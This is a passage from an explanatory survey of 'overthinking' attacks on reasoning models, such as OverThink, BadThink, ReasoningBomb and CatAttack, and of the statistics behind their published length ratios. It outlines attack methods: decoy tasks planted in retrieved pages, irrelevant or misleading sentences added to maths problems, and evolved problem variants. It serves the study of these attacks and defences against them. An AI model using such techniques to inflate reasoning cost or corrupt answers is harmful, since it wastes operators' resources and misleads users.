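|---|---|---|
| Average response to AIME 2024 problems | 11,926 | 1.6× |
| Average response to SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions | 4,267 | 4.4× |
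| Mean of the SimpleQA and SimpleBench averages | 2,713 | 6.9× |
| Average response to SimpleQA questions | 1,158 | 16.2× |
| Average length of the attack prompt | 181 | 103.7× |

The claim of 6–7 times matches the third row. All of these denominators are valid, but they suit different purposes. An operator whose users mostly ask short factual questions might reasonably use SimpleQA. AIME is the better comparison for showing that the puzzles are worse than difficult but legitimate work, and the increase over AIME is modest.

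The averages also combine very different systems. Two of the ten models don't write a separate reasoning trace (DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2), five are open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2, Nemotron-3-Nano, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-32B), and three are commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview). With the middle version of the attack, the average length ranged from 2,688 tokens on Kimi-K2 to 30,924 on MiniMax-M2. The open models had a limit of 32,768 tokens, so some of these counts might have been higher without it.

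### Changing the question or the comparison

The attack in *Inducing Overthink* changes the logical structure of existing problems, for example by removing a premise or swapping the questions of two problems. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines the best candidates, to find versions that produce long traces with many signs of hesitation. The abstract on the ICML 2026 website reports an increase in length of up to 26.1× on MATH, a set of competition problems. The four models tested were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

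The baseline is the set of unmodified problems, but an evolved problem may combine parts of several originals, so it may not have a single counterpart. It may also have no correct answer. The "up to" 26.1× figure is the highest result, so it isn't comparable to another study's average, such as BadThink's ratios of about 7× to 18× on MATH-500, which are averages for single models.

*ExtendAttack* (2025) instead tries to preserve the answer by adding unnecessary work to the question itself. On maths and coding benchmarks, it sometimes lengthened responses less than OverThink did, but it preserved accuracy better. On o3 and o3-mini, it lengthened responses more than any other attack in the comparison, with only a small loss of accuracy.

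The same experiments found that OverThink had little effect on o3. Other retests of OverThink have also produced results far from the 46× that Kumar and colleagues reported for o1 on SQuAD:

- On maths problems with a 14B DeepSeek model, Liu and colleagues found that only 20% of traces grew to more than twice the median clean length.
- *ReasoningBomb* gives OverThink an output-to-input ratio of 5.85×, largely because its prompts averaged 1,355 tokens.

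*ExtendAttack* attributes the weak result on o3 to the model recognising and ignoring a fixed template. The ratio could also be low because maths and coding problems tend to have longer clean traces than SQuAD's short factual questions, so the same number of added tokens would give a lower ratio. Separating the two explanations requires the clean and adversarial token counts.

### Reasoning effort changes the clean length

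Many providers let users control how much a model reasons, either with levels such as low, medium and high or with a maximum number of reasoning tokens. *ReasoningBomb* ran GPT-5 at medium effort and gave Claude and Gemini a budget of 32,000 reasoning tokens. These settings change the length of the clean trace, which is the ratio's denominator. If an attack adds 5,000 tokens at any setting, lowering the effort so that the clean trace shrinks from 1,000 tokens to 250 raises the ratio from 6× to 21×.

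The reasoning-effort setting can also change the number of added tokens. In OverThink's test on o1, the clean length and the added tokens both roughly doubled between low and high effort, so the ratio changed little. One can't predict which way the ratio will move, so a study has to report the setting and use the same one for the clean and attacked runs.

An instruction to be brief works in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues tried several such instructions as defences. Telling the model to be concise reduced the multiple from 20.79× to 8.55× on DeepSeek-R1, and from 24.72× to 3.30× on Qwen-Plus. If the clean runs did not have the same instruction, these reductions partly show that a model told to be brief writes less with or without an attack.

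Models also use more tokens on harder problems without being told to. In the *ReasoningBomb* tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 401 tokens on SimpleQA's factual questions and 9,591 on AIME's competition problems. An attack that added 10,000 tokens to each would have a ratio of about 26× on SimpleQA and 2× on AIME. The same attack would have an even higher ratio on easy questions if the model normally answered them in fewer tokens.

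This can make an efficient model look vulnerable. With AIME as the denominator, the middle version of ReasoningBomb has a ratio of 3.1× on GPT-5 and 1.2× on DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-5 generated only 6,783 tokens per puzzle, less than a third of DeepSeek-R1's 21,538. The commercial models ran on only a tenth of each large dataset, so GPT-5's AIME average comes from three problems. All three commercial models in that test date from 2025, as does GPT-5.1 in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Newer models may have different clean lengths, in which case these ratios would not apply to them even if the attacks still added as many tokens.

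### Which figures can be compared?

The table sets the main results side by side. It covers the main BadThink tests at both padding lengths.

| Study | Published figure | Denominator | Problems | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, optimised padding | 7.10× to 63.85×, mean of ratios | Clean trace for the same problem | MATH-500, GSM8K | From a 5% gain to an 86% loss |
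| Liu and colleagues, loop baseline | 1.73× to 203.60×, mean of ratios | Clean trace for the same problem | MATH-500, GSM8K | From no change to a 29% loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5.32× to 24.72×, ratio of means | Average clean trace for the same questions | HotpotQA, MuSiQue | Gains of 9 to 34 percentage points |
| *ReasoningBomb* | 46.83× to 286.69×, output-to-input ratio | Length of the attack prompt | Newly written puzzles | Not among its measures |
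| *Inducing Overthink* | Up to 26.1× | Responses to unmodified problems | MATH | Altered problems may have no correct answer |

The safest comparisons are within one study, between attacks on the same model and the same problems. All the attacks then share a denominator, so a higher ratio means more added tokens. BadThink's optimised padding and loop baseline meet this condition on the 7B model, as do the three versions of ReasoningBomb if one compares their token counts.

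When comparing studies, one can at least use ratios that were averaged the same way. BadThink's figures should be compared with the means of ratios from Zhang and colleagues (12.7× to 43.5×), and OverThink's with the ratios of means from Zhang and colleagues. Even then, the comparison is rough because the models and datasets differ. The 286.69× figure can't be compared with any of the length ratios.

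Ratios still have some advantages over raw token counts. They account for differences in problem difficulty. An extra 3,000 tokens may be unremarkable on a competition problem that normally takes 20,000, but they are a drastic change on a question that normally takes 300. Dividing the length of each adversarial trace by the length of its own clean trace puts easy and hard problems on one scale. Ratios also account for some models writing more than others. MiniMax-M2 generated far more tokens than Kimi-K2 on the ReasoningBomb puzzles, but it also generated five times as many as Kimi-K2 did on the AIME problems, where there was no attack.

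This defence is strongest when an attack multiplies the length of the trace. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, the clean length rose by between 36% and 117% from HotpotQA to MuSiQue, depending on the model. The number of tokens added by the attack would have risen by the same percentages if the attack multiplied lengths, and not at all if it added a fixed amount. It rose by between 2% and 43%. For four of the five models (all but Qwen-Plus), assuming a fixed number of added tokens would have predicted the MuSiQue result better than assuming a fixed ratio.

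## How much of a ratio is chance?

A reasoning model run twice on the same clean input usually produces traces of different lengths. Dividing the second length by the first might give 0.8 or 1.3, even though there was no attack. A length ratio based on one clean run and one adversarial run reflects both this random variation and any effect of the attack.

Most of this variation comes from sampling. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one different pick can change the rest of the trace. One run may find a short method straight away, while another may start on a long one or check a correct result three times.

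A setting called temperature controls how random the token choices are. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which ought to make every run identical. But *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) found that scores at temperature zero varied between runs about as much as at 0.7. This test measured scores, not lengths, and used GPT-4.1 Nano, which is not a reasoning model. The paper suggests several possible causes but tests none of them. One is servers processing many users' requests in batches. Batching can slightly change how numbers are rounded inside the model, which is enough to reverse a near-tie between two tokens.

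### How much do lengths vary?

The largest set of measurements is for ordinary language models. In *CASTILLO*, Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025) gave 13 open models prompts from seven datasets of general instructions and programming tasks, and generated ten responses to each prompt with fixed settings. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten lengths divided by their mean, averaged between 7% and 45% depending on the model and dataset. It was particularly high on some of the programming tasks.

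None of the 13 models in CASTILLO is a reasoning model. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues mention reasoning models only as a possible extension, in which they would count the trace and the answer separately. Reasoning traces could well vary more, because they are longer and have no natural length, but this can't be tested with the CASTILLO data.

Some of the ten responses also repeated themselves or rambled, in some cases until they reached the limit of 15,000 tokens. This happened for 956 of roughly 144,000 combinations of prompt and model, and one small model accounted for over 40% of those cases. Even these few cases can dominate an average. If one run of a prompt takes 500 tokens and the next reaches the limit, the ratio is 30.

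*Robust Length Prediction* (2026) found the same pattern with 16 responses per prompt. For a typical prompt, lengths differed from the median by 11.5% to 18.2%, depending on the model and task. For many prompts, the lengths also had a heavy tail, meaning very long responses were more common than in a bell curve.

*ReasonBENCH* does include reasoning models. Potatmitis and colleagues ran twelve models 30 times on each of six tasks and recorded cost as well as accuracy. They classify all twelve as reasoning models:

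- OpenAI: o4-mini, GPT-5 mini and nano, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, and GPT-OSS 120B
- DeepSeek: R1 and V3.2
- Others: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B Thinking and GLM-4.5 Air

Some reasoning models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, can also answer without a reasoning trace. The paper's other main comparison, of ten prompting strategies, used GPT-4.1 Nano, so it doesn't apply to reasoning models.

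Token use varied between runs for all twelve models. On the paper's standardised scale, the variation was lowest for Gemini 3 Flash (0.64) and highest for GLM-4.5 Air (1.25), with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.75 and GPT-5.4 mini at 1.20. The scale can rank models, but its values don't translate into percentages of tokens. GPT-5.4 mini was among the steadier models in accuracy but had the second most variable token use.

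A more recent test comes close to running the same input twice. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 attempt each of the 30 problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition ten times, five with reasoning effort set to high and five with the setting left out. According to Anthropic's documentation, the default is also high, so the two conditions should have been equivalent. Requests still cost an average of 8.0 cents in the first condition and 7.0 cents in the second, a ratio of 1.15.

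The difference may not be due to chance alone, since its 95% confidence interval, from 0.2 to 2.0 cents, excludes zero. The explicit setting might have an undocumented effect, or the order might matter, because the explicit request always came first in the queue. Whatever the cause, if an attack study found a ratio of 1.15 on this model, there would be little reason to attribute it to the attack. The median costs were almost the same, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents, so most of the gap came from a minority of expensive runs.

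### What chance alone would produce

Suppose the natural logarithm of the length follows a bell curve across runs on the same problem, with standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.35, about two-thirds of runs are between 0.7 and 1.4 times the median length.

With no attack, the logarithm of the ratio of two runs has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ√2, because both runs vary. The probability that the ratio exceeds a threshold t is

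P(r > t) = 1 − Φ(ln t / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. For σ = 0.35, σ√2 is 0.495. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, or 1.40 standard deviations above zero, and the probability of exceeding that is about 8%. The expected mean of ratios is exp(σ²), which is 1.13. It is above 1 because doublings and halvings don't cancel out in an ordinary average: the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25.

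The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ. The first and last rows correspond to the lowest and highest averages in CASTILLO.

| σ | Coefficient of variation | Second run over 1.5× the first | Over 2× | Over 4× | Mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 7% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 8% | 0.7% | below 0.01% | 1.04 |
| 0.35 | 36% | 21% | 8% | 0.3% | 1.13 |
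| 0.43 | 45% | 25% | 13% | 1.1% | 1.20 |

These figures are illustrative because they assume σ = 0.35, a value not measured on any reasoning model. The results depend heavily on this assumption. A doubling by chance is rare at σ = 0.20 but happens to about one problem in eight at σ = 0.43. Heavy tails would also make ratios above 4 more common than in the table. A study that reports an exceedance rate therefore has to measure the variation in its own models and problems.

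Chance matters much less for the largest published ratios. In a comparison the size of OverThink's main one, with five problems and one run per condition, a σ of 0.35 gives the geometric mean ratio a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The 18× ratio is therefore imprecise, but random variation of this kind could not produce it without an attack.

### CatAttack

CatAttack, developed by Rajeev and colleagues, has much smaller effects, so chance is a serious alternative explanation. It adds one of three short texts to a maths problem: general advice about saving money, a fact about cats, or a question suggesting a wrong answer. None of these changes the problem. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Rajeev and colleagues tested the texts on 225 problems from nine sources, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions.

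They did account for chance when they measured errors. They ran every clean problem ten times to find how often a model got it wrong anyway, and reported the error rate under attack as a multiple of this baseline:

| Model | Advice | Cat fact | Suggested answer | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7× | 1.0× | 2.0× | 3.0× |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94× | 1.24× | 1.24× | 2.83× |

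The last column gives the paper's main result. DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the error rate of the distilled model, a smaller model trained on R1's output, rose to 8.0%. But these higher rates count a problem as an error if any of the three texts led to a wrong answer. Even without an attack, a model that fails 1.5% of the time will fail at least once in three attempts up to 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). The same calculation for the distilled model gives up to 8.2%.

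These are upper limits, because errors tend to recur on the same difficult problems. The paper doesn't specify whether the clean baseline also had three attempts. If it had only one, chance could explain most or all of the threefold increase. The single-text columns are a fairer comparison and show a smaller effect, between 1.0× and 2.0×. The cat fact did not raise DeepSeek-R1's error rate, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

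Correctness also varies between runs on current models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 14 models answered the same 294 questions twice, and 5.4% of the results changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Claude Sonnet 5 got 16 questions wrong that it had got right the first time, and 12 right that it had got wrong. If someone had added an irrelevant sentence before the second run and counted only the new errors, the sentence would have appeared to cause all 16 of Sonnet 5's, or errors on 5.4% of the questions.

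For length, the March 2025 version describes no comparison with repeated clean runs. It gives the percentage of responses that exceeded 1.5, 2 and 4 times the original length:

| | Over 1.5× | Over 2× | Over 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance alone, if σ = 0.35* | *21%* | *8%* | *0.3%* |
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

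The figures for o1 are close to what chance would produce in the illustration, and a σ of 0.43 would match them more closely, giving 25%, 13% and 1.1% at the three thresholds. CatAttack may still have affected o1, because nobody has reported how much o1's response lengths vary by chance on these problems. If its σ were 0.20, chance would explain very little of the result. The o3-mini figures are lower than the illustration's at the two lower thresholds but ten times as high at 4×, which could reflect either a heavy tail or a strong effect on a few problems.

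Chance is a poor explanation for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's results. Without an attack, either run is equally likely to be longer, so shortened responses should be as common as lengthened ones. If 42% of responses grew by more than a factor of 1.5 by chance, another 42% should have shrunk by as much, leaving only 16% in between. The bell-curve calculation reaches the model's rates only if σ is about 1 or higher, which corresponds to a coefficient of variation well over 100%. DeepSeek-R1 is harder to judge because it would need a σ of 0.5 to 0.6, which is above the averages in CASTILLO but not implausible for a reasoning model.

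The paper's claim that CatAttack doubles the length of responses at least 16% of the time holds for the two DeepSeek models but not for o1 or o3-mini. Si and colleagues also tested CatAttack on two open reasoning models and found that it did not reliably lead to long reasoning.

The paper also doesn't state whether the length table combines the three added texts, but the percentages suggest that it does. The rates for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (42.17%, 32.5% and 15.33%) correspond exactly to 253, 195 and 92 responses out of 600. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also fit 600, but none of the three sets fits 225 or 675 (three times 225). Most likely, the table covers three texts on 200 problems, with every response counted separately.

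Counting every response separately leaves the expected chance rates unchanged. If the table instead used the longest of the three responses to each problem, chance alone would produce a ratio above 2 for about 18% of problems at σ = 0.35, rather than 8%.

Rajeev and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025. *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, Weights & Biases' short summary of the conference version, reports that they added the texts to 1,000 grade-school problems and that some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. The summary mentions longer outputs but gives no rates for them, so the figures above should be read as results from the March version.

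### Measuring the variation directly

The most direct remedy is a rerun baseline, in which the researcher runs each clean input twice, divides the second response length by the first, and summarises these ratios in the same way as the attack ratios. If 16% of responses more than double in length under attack and 8% do so when the clean input is rerun, the attack accounts for roughly 8 percentage points. This method doesn't require assuming a bell curve or a value of σ, and heavy tails appear in the baseline as they do in the attack results.

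*Think or Remember* (2026), which examines whether AI agents should keep their earlier reasoning in the text they reread at each step, includes a control for chance. One condition keeps the reasoning, and a second repeats the first from the same starting point, so the treatment can't explain any difference in cost between them.

The baseline should match the attack comparison in every other respect, including the model version, reasoning effort and token limit. If the attack has three attempts at each problem, the clean input should have three as well. Mixing clean and adversarial requests in random order also prevents a change on the provider's servers from affecting only one condition. Moon used a fixed order, so such a change is another possible explanation for the 15% difference in cost.

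Running each problem several times per condition reduces the noise. If the researcher averages the log lengths of k clean runs and k adversarial runs, the standard deviation of the log ratio falls from σ√2 to σ√(2/k). With σ = 0.35 and five runs per condition, the probability of getting a ratio above 1.5 by chance falls from 21% to about 3%, and the probability of getting one above 2 falls from 8% to about 0.1%. Repeated runs also let the researcher estimate σ, which isn't possible from a single pair of runs.

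On a fixed budget, running each problem more times means testing fewer problems. More runs give a better estimate for each problem, which helps in counting how many problems the attack affected. To estimate the average effect across a dataset, it is usually better to spend the same money on additional problems, because attacks affect some problems more than others.

### Pairing and confidence intervals

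Lengths vary more between problems than between runs of one problem. *TailSieve* (2026) describes an experiment with eight responses to each of 64 prompts at several stages of a model's training. Differences between prompts accounted for most of the variation in length. Such differences would hide small effects if researchers treated all clean runs and all adversarial runs as two independent groups and compared their average lengths.

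A paired analysis compares each problem only with itself. The researcher calculates ln a − ln c for every problem, which cancels out whatever makes that problem long in both conditions. Averaging these differences and exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the length ratios.

Moon's results show how much pairing can help, although they are for dollar costs rather than log ratios. The 95% intervals for the average cost were 4.4 to 10.1 cents with the setting left out and 5.1 to 11.6 cents with it included. Treating the conditions as independent would have given an interval for the difference roughly 8.6 cents wide. The paired interval was 1.8 cents wide, because problems that were expensive in one condition were also expensive in the other.

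Moon calculated these intervals with a bootstrap that resamples whole problems. It draws 30 problems at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each problem's runs. It then recalculates the averages and the difference between them. Each interval spans the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 such draws. The same procedure works for any summary of length ratios, including the median and the exceedance rate.

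Resampling single runs instead would make the interval too narrow, because it would treat five runs of one problem as five separate problems. The same applies to CatAttack's length table if it does combine three texts, since three adversarial responses to one problem share the same clean problem and possibly the same clean run. A shared clean run that happens to be short would then raise all three ratios at once. Even a correct interval has limits with few problems because, as Moon notes, a bootstrap can't produce a rare, very long run if the original data don't contain one.

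An easier check, which needs no new data, is to count shortened responses as well as lengthened ones. With a threshold of 2, researchers would report the number of ratios below 0.5 as well as the number above 2. Chance alone should make the two counts roughly equal. If 10% of responses more than double in length and 9% shrink to less than half, there is little sign of a general lengthening. If only 1% shrink that much, there is good evidence of one. Rajeev and colleagues' plots of original against modified lengths for the two DeepSeek models show the shortened responses, but their table includes only increases.

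The check can miss an attack that lengthens some traces and shortens others. The counts of longer and shorter traces would both rise, but the difference between them might stay close to zero. Comparing each count with its rerun baseline would reveal the change.

### Control inputs

A rerun baseline measures how much the length of the trace varies when the input stays the same. But an attack usually adds text, and any added text might change the length, for instance because the model reasons about whether the text is relevant. A control input, which has harmless text of the same length in the same place, helps account for this effect.

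If h is the number of tokens generated on the control input, the length ratio splits into two parts:

a / c = (h / c) × (a / h)

Suppose the clean run takes 1,000 tokens, the control run 1,500 and the adversarial run 3,000. The length ratio is 3, of which a factor of 1.5 comes from adding any text and a factor of 2 from the content of the attack. An operator who only wants to know how many extra tokens the input causes can use the full ratio, but a researcher who claims that a particular sentence or decoy disrupts the model's reasoning needs the factor of 2.

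The right control depends on the attack. For an attack that plants a task in a retrieved document, it could be the same document with an ordinary paragraph of equal length in place of the task. For CatAttack, it could be a neutral sentence, although the cat fact is already close to one. DeepSeek-R1's error rate was 1.0× its normal rate with the cat fact and doubled with the suggested answer, which suggests that the extra errors came from the content of the suggested answer and not merely from adding a sentence. The paper doesn't break down the length results by text, so they can't be compared in the same way. Using several control sentences is safer, because a single one may have an unexpected effect.

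### Choosing the strongest attack

Researchers often generate many candidate attacks, measure the length ratio of each and keep the one with the highest. That attack may be the strongest, but it probably also had lucky runs. Because of this selection effect, known as the winner's curse, its measured ratio is too high on average, even if every measurement was unbiased.

The table shows the size of the effect in the simplest case, where all candidates are equally strong and their ratios differ only by chance. It assumes σ = 0.35, one problem and an accurately known clean length. Each entry is the geometric mean of the factor by which the winner's ratio exceeds its true value.

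| Runs per candidate | Best of 10 candidates | Best of 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

If 100 candidates all truly double the length of the trace and the researcher runs each one once, the winner will appear to make it almost five times as long. The inflation is smaller when candidates differ in strength, because the winner's rank then depends more on its real effect. Testing candidates on several problems also reduces the inflation without eliminating it, as does averaging the logarithms of repeated runs, which Kumar and colleagues did in their search for decoys.

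Repeated attempts can produce apparent successes by chance. In the search behind CatAttack, Rajeev and colleagues started with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek-V3, a cheaper model without a separate reasoning trace, had answered correctly. They tried up to 20 modifications of each problem and found one that led to a wrong answer in 574 cases, or 35%. If DeepSeek-V3 erred at random on just over 2% of attempts, 20 attempts would produce at least one error for about 35% of problems, even if no modification had any effect.

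The later steps were stricter. Only 114 of the 574 modified problems also led DeepSeek-R1 to a wrong answer, and when the researchers checked those by hand, only 60% still had the same meaning as the original problem. They then chose three texts that worked regardless of the problem and tested them on a separate sample. The error multiples for the single texts come from this test, so luck during the search did not inflate them.

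A length study needs the same separation. Once the researcher has chosen a candidate, the published ratio should use only fresh runs of that candidate, preferably on problems not used in the search, since an attack may also exploit peculiarities of those problems. If the researcher chose candidates or problems by their ratios, the clean inputs need fresh runs too, because that choice favours clean runs that happened to be short.

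Selection also affects which results a paper presents. One of CatAttack's published examples went from 2,346 tokens to 16,420, a ratio of 7.0, but an example chosen from hundreds of pairs is weak evidence of the typical effect. An "up to" figure has the same weakness, because chance has probably raised the highest of many ratios.

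## Does a longer trace mean worse reasoning?

Once repeated runs have ruled out chance, a length ratio of 2.5 shows that the model wrote more, but the extra text could be almost anything. Suppose a user asks what 12 pens cost, and a shop's web page lists them at three for £2. On the clean page, the model's trace has 12 words: "Twelve pens make four groups of three. Four times £2 is £8." Here are four invented alternatives of 30 words each (counting words instead of tokens to keep the example simple):

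- Useful checking: "Twelve pens make four groups of three. Four times £2 is £8. Check: £8 over twelve is about 67p each, and three of those cost £2. The answer is £8."
- Repetition: "Twelve pens make four groups of three. Four times £2 is £8. So twelve pens make four groups, and four times £2 is £8. Yes, four times £2 is £8."
- Work on an irrelevant task in the page: "Twelve pens make four groups of three, so £8. The page also asks for the primes below 20: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. That makes eight."
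- Hesitation over a page with two prices: "One line gives £2 for three, another £3 for three. That makes £8 or £12. The first may be out of date. Or the second. £8? Perhaps £12. Probably £8."

Each trace has a length ratio of 2.5 and ends with the answer £8. The check could have caught a mistake, while the repetition achieves nothing. The list of primes is what an attacker would want, and OverThink's contextual correctness would not detect it if the final answer mentioned only the pens. The hesitation is harder to judge because the page contradicts itself, so some extra thought is reasonable, and the best answer would tell the user about both prices.

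### Length and accuracy across problems

One way to test whether longer traces are worse is to compare their length with the accuracy of their answers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* with eight model configurations: two sizes of the open model GPT-OSS, each at three levels of reasoning effort; a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output; and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They generated 25 responses to each question in four sets of hard maths and science problems. For each model and problem set, they sorted the responses by length into five equal groups and correlated the groups' lengths with their average accuracy. A correlation of −1 means that accuracy falls in a straight line as length grows, and 0 means no linear relationship.

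The correlation between response length and accuracy averaged −0.594 over the 32 combinations of model and problem set, so longer responses were usually less accurate. It was positive in only three combinations (0.504, 0.682 and 0.871), all with the larger GPT-OSS model at low effort. Perhaps a model that normally reasons briefly gains more from a longer trace. Each correlation is calculated from only five averages, so it looks stronger than it would across single responses.

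The pattern also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sorted responses to MATH-500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups and 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was 84.4% in the longest group, higher than in any of the six next-longest groups.

Problem difficulty seriously confounds these comparisons. Hard problems lead to both long traces and wrong answers, so length and accuracy can be negatively correlated even if added length does no harm. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time in about 1,000 tokens and a hard one 30% of the time in about 5,000, and that on each problem its longer and shorter runs are equally accurate. If we pooled all the runs, short traces would be right three times as often as long ones, but shortening the traces on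 the hard problem would not improve accuracy.

Incorrect responses can be much longer than correct ones. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, tested two open models with 1.5 billion parameters each. On MATH, one model averaged 2,460 tokens for correct responses and 6,106 for incorrect ones. The other averaged 2,907 and 6,521. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the problems and how much from the extra reasoning.

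### The same question at different lengths

An attack study compares runs of the same problem, so evidence from within problems is more relevant. Su and colleagues generated ten responses to each question without changing the input and ranked them by length. They then averaged accuracy across all the questions at each rank, from shortest to longest.

Accuracy was highest among the shorter responses and declined among longer ones. For the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it peaked at the fourth-shortest response on GSM8K's grade-school problems and at the second-shortest on MATH. For the other model, DeepScaler, it peaked at the second-shortest on GSM8K and the shortest on MATH. Some of the negative relationship between length and accuracy therefore remains when the problem is held constant.

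This still doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors. A model that makes an early mistake may produce a longer response because it tries to repair the mistake. The 8,000-token limit may also explain part of the decline, since a response that runs out of tokens has no answer to mark as correct.

Chen and colleagues also compared long and short responses to the same question. They generated 48 responses per question and took separate majority votes among the longest half and the shortest half. The shorter half's vote was more accurate on all four problem sets with both models, but often only slightly. It led by 0.1 to 4.0 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort and by 1.5 to 10.6 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-120B had a correlation of −0.680 between length and accuracy, yet voting among the shorter responses instead of the longer ones gained only 1.3 points.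 Voting hides some errors in single responses, so the difference between individual long and short traces could be larger.

Researchers can also change the trace length deliberately. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 and o1 questions from 13 benchmarks, either one at a time or in batches of up to 15 per prompt. With batches of 15, the average number of reasoning tokens per question fell from 2,950 to 710, while average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. So the models didn't need most of their usual tokens to maintain their average accuracy.

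The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence against long traces. In each batch, the model also saw other questions from the same benchmark, which may have helped regardless of trace length. More than a third of DeepSeek-R1's average gain came from one benchmark, SciTab, where its accuracy rose from 71% to 97%, while o1's rose by one point.

An attack can also lengthen a trace by giving the model extra work that doesn't interfere with the original task. OverThink made o1's traces about 13 times longer on FreshQA without lowering its accuracy. We therefore can't predict how a particular attack will affect the answers from the decline that Su and colleagues found among naturally long runs.

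### The deep-thinking ratio

As an alternative to length, Chen and colleagues propose a measure of how the model calculates each token. A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally chooses the next token from the probabilities calculated after the last layer. Applying the same calculation to an earlier layer gives a provisional prediction. The deep-thinking ratio measures how often these predictions remain unsettled until late in the stack:

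1. For every token in the response, calculate the probabilities of all possible tokens after each layer.
2. Compare each layer's probabilities, q, with those of the last layer, p. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. D is zero if p and q are identical.
3. Find the first layer at which D is 0.5 or less. This is where the token settles.
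4. Count the token as a deep-thinking token if it settles at least 85% of the way through the stack. In a model with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later.
5. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the number of tokens in the response.

In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while the tokens after an equals sign settled late. A high ratio is meant to indicate a trace with more real computation per token and less filler.

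The deep-thinking ratio had an average correlation of 0.687 with accuracy. The correlation was negative in two of the 32 combinations, both on AIME 2024, at −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. In both, token count predicted accuracy much better, with correlations of −0.827 and −0.869. A rule of preferring shorter responses had an average correlation of 0.594 and did better than the deep-thinking ratio in 12 of the 32 combinations. All these figures come from the same five-group method, so difficulty may affect them too.

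The deep-thinking ratio is a share of a response's tokens, so it can mislead when lengths differ greatly. On one AIME 2025 question, GPT-OSS-120B gave a correct response of 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0% and a wrong one of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%. The wrong response had the lower ratio but more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens, about 3,850 compared with 710. In that response, the model failed to find a solution and ended with a guess.

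For the same reason, an attack that adds easy text would lower the ratio even if the model did all of its original work. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B, which lowered its deep-thinking ratio but improved its accuracy. They warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings. The correlation on AIME 2025 also depended on the formula, changing from 0.869 to −0.698 when they replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

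### How the steps fit together

Two traces of the same length can also differ in how directly their steps lead to the solution. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) studied this with Tents, a grid-based logic puzzle. They used language models to split each trace into single claims, such as what a cell contains, and to link each claim to the earlier ones it follows from. A program then checked claims against the puzzle's rules and solution.

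Their efficiency score treats the reasoning as a flow through these links. One unit starts out divided equally among the claims that don't follow from any others. It moves along the links and splits equally wherever a claim leads to several more. The score is

efficiency = (log V − H) / (log V − log S)

where V is the number of claims in the trace, S is the smallest number of claims that states the whole solution, and H is the entropy of the flow, which is higher when the flow is more spread out. Suppose a trace has 100 claims and the solution needs 10. The score is 0 if the flow is spread equally over all 100, about 0.5 if it is spread equally over 32, and 1 if it is spread equally over 10.

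Across 85 traces that solved the puzzle, the correlation between efficiency and token count was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.13). But this figure combines three models that behaved differently. The correlation was −0.399 for DeepSeek V3.2, −0.397 for Qwen3 235B and 0.176 for Kimi K2. Only Qwen3's was statistically significant, and each is based on just 20 to 35 traces. Longer traces may well be less focused for some models, even though the combined result shows no relationship.

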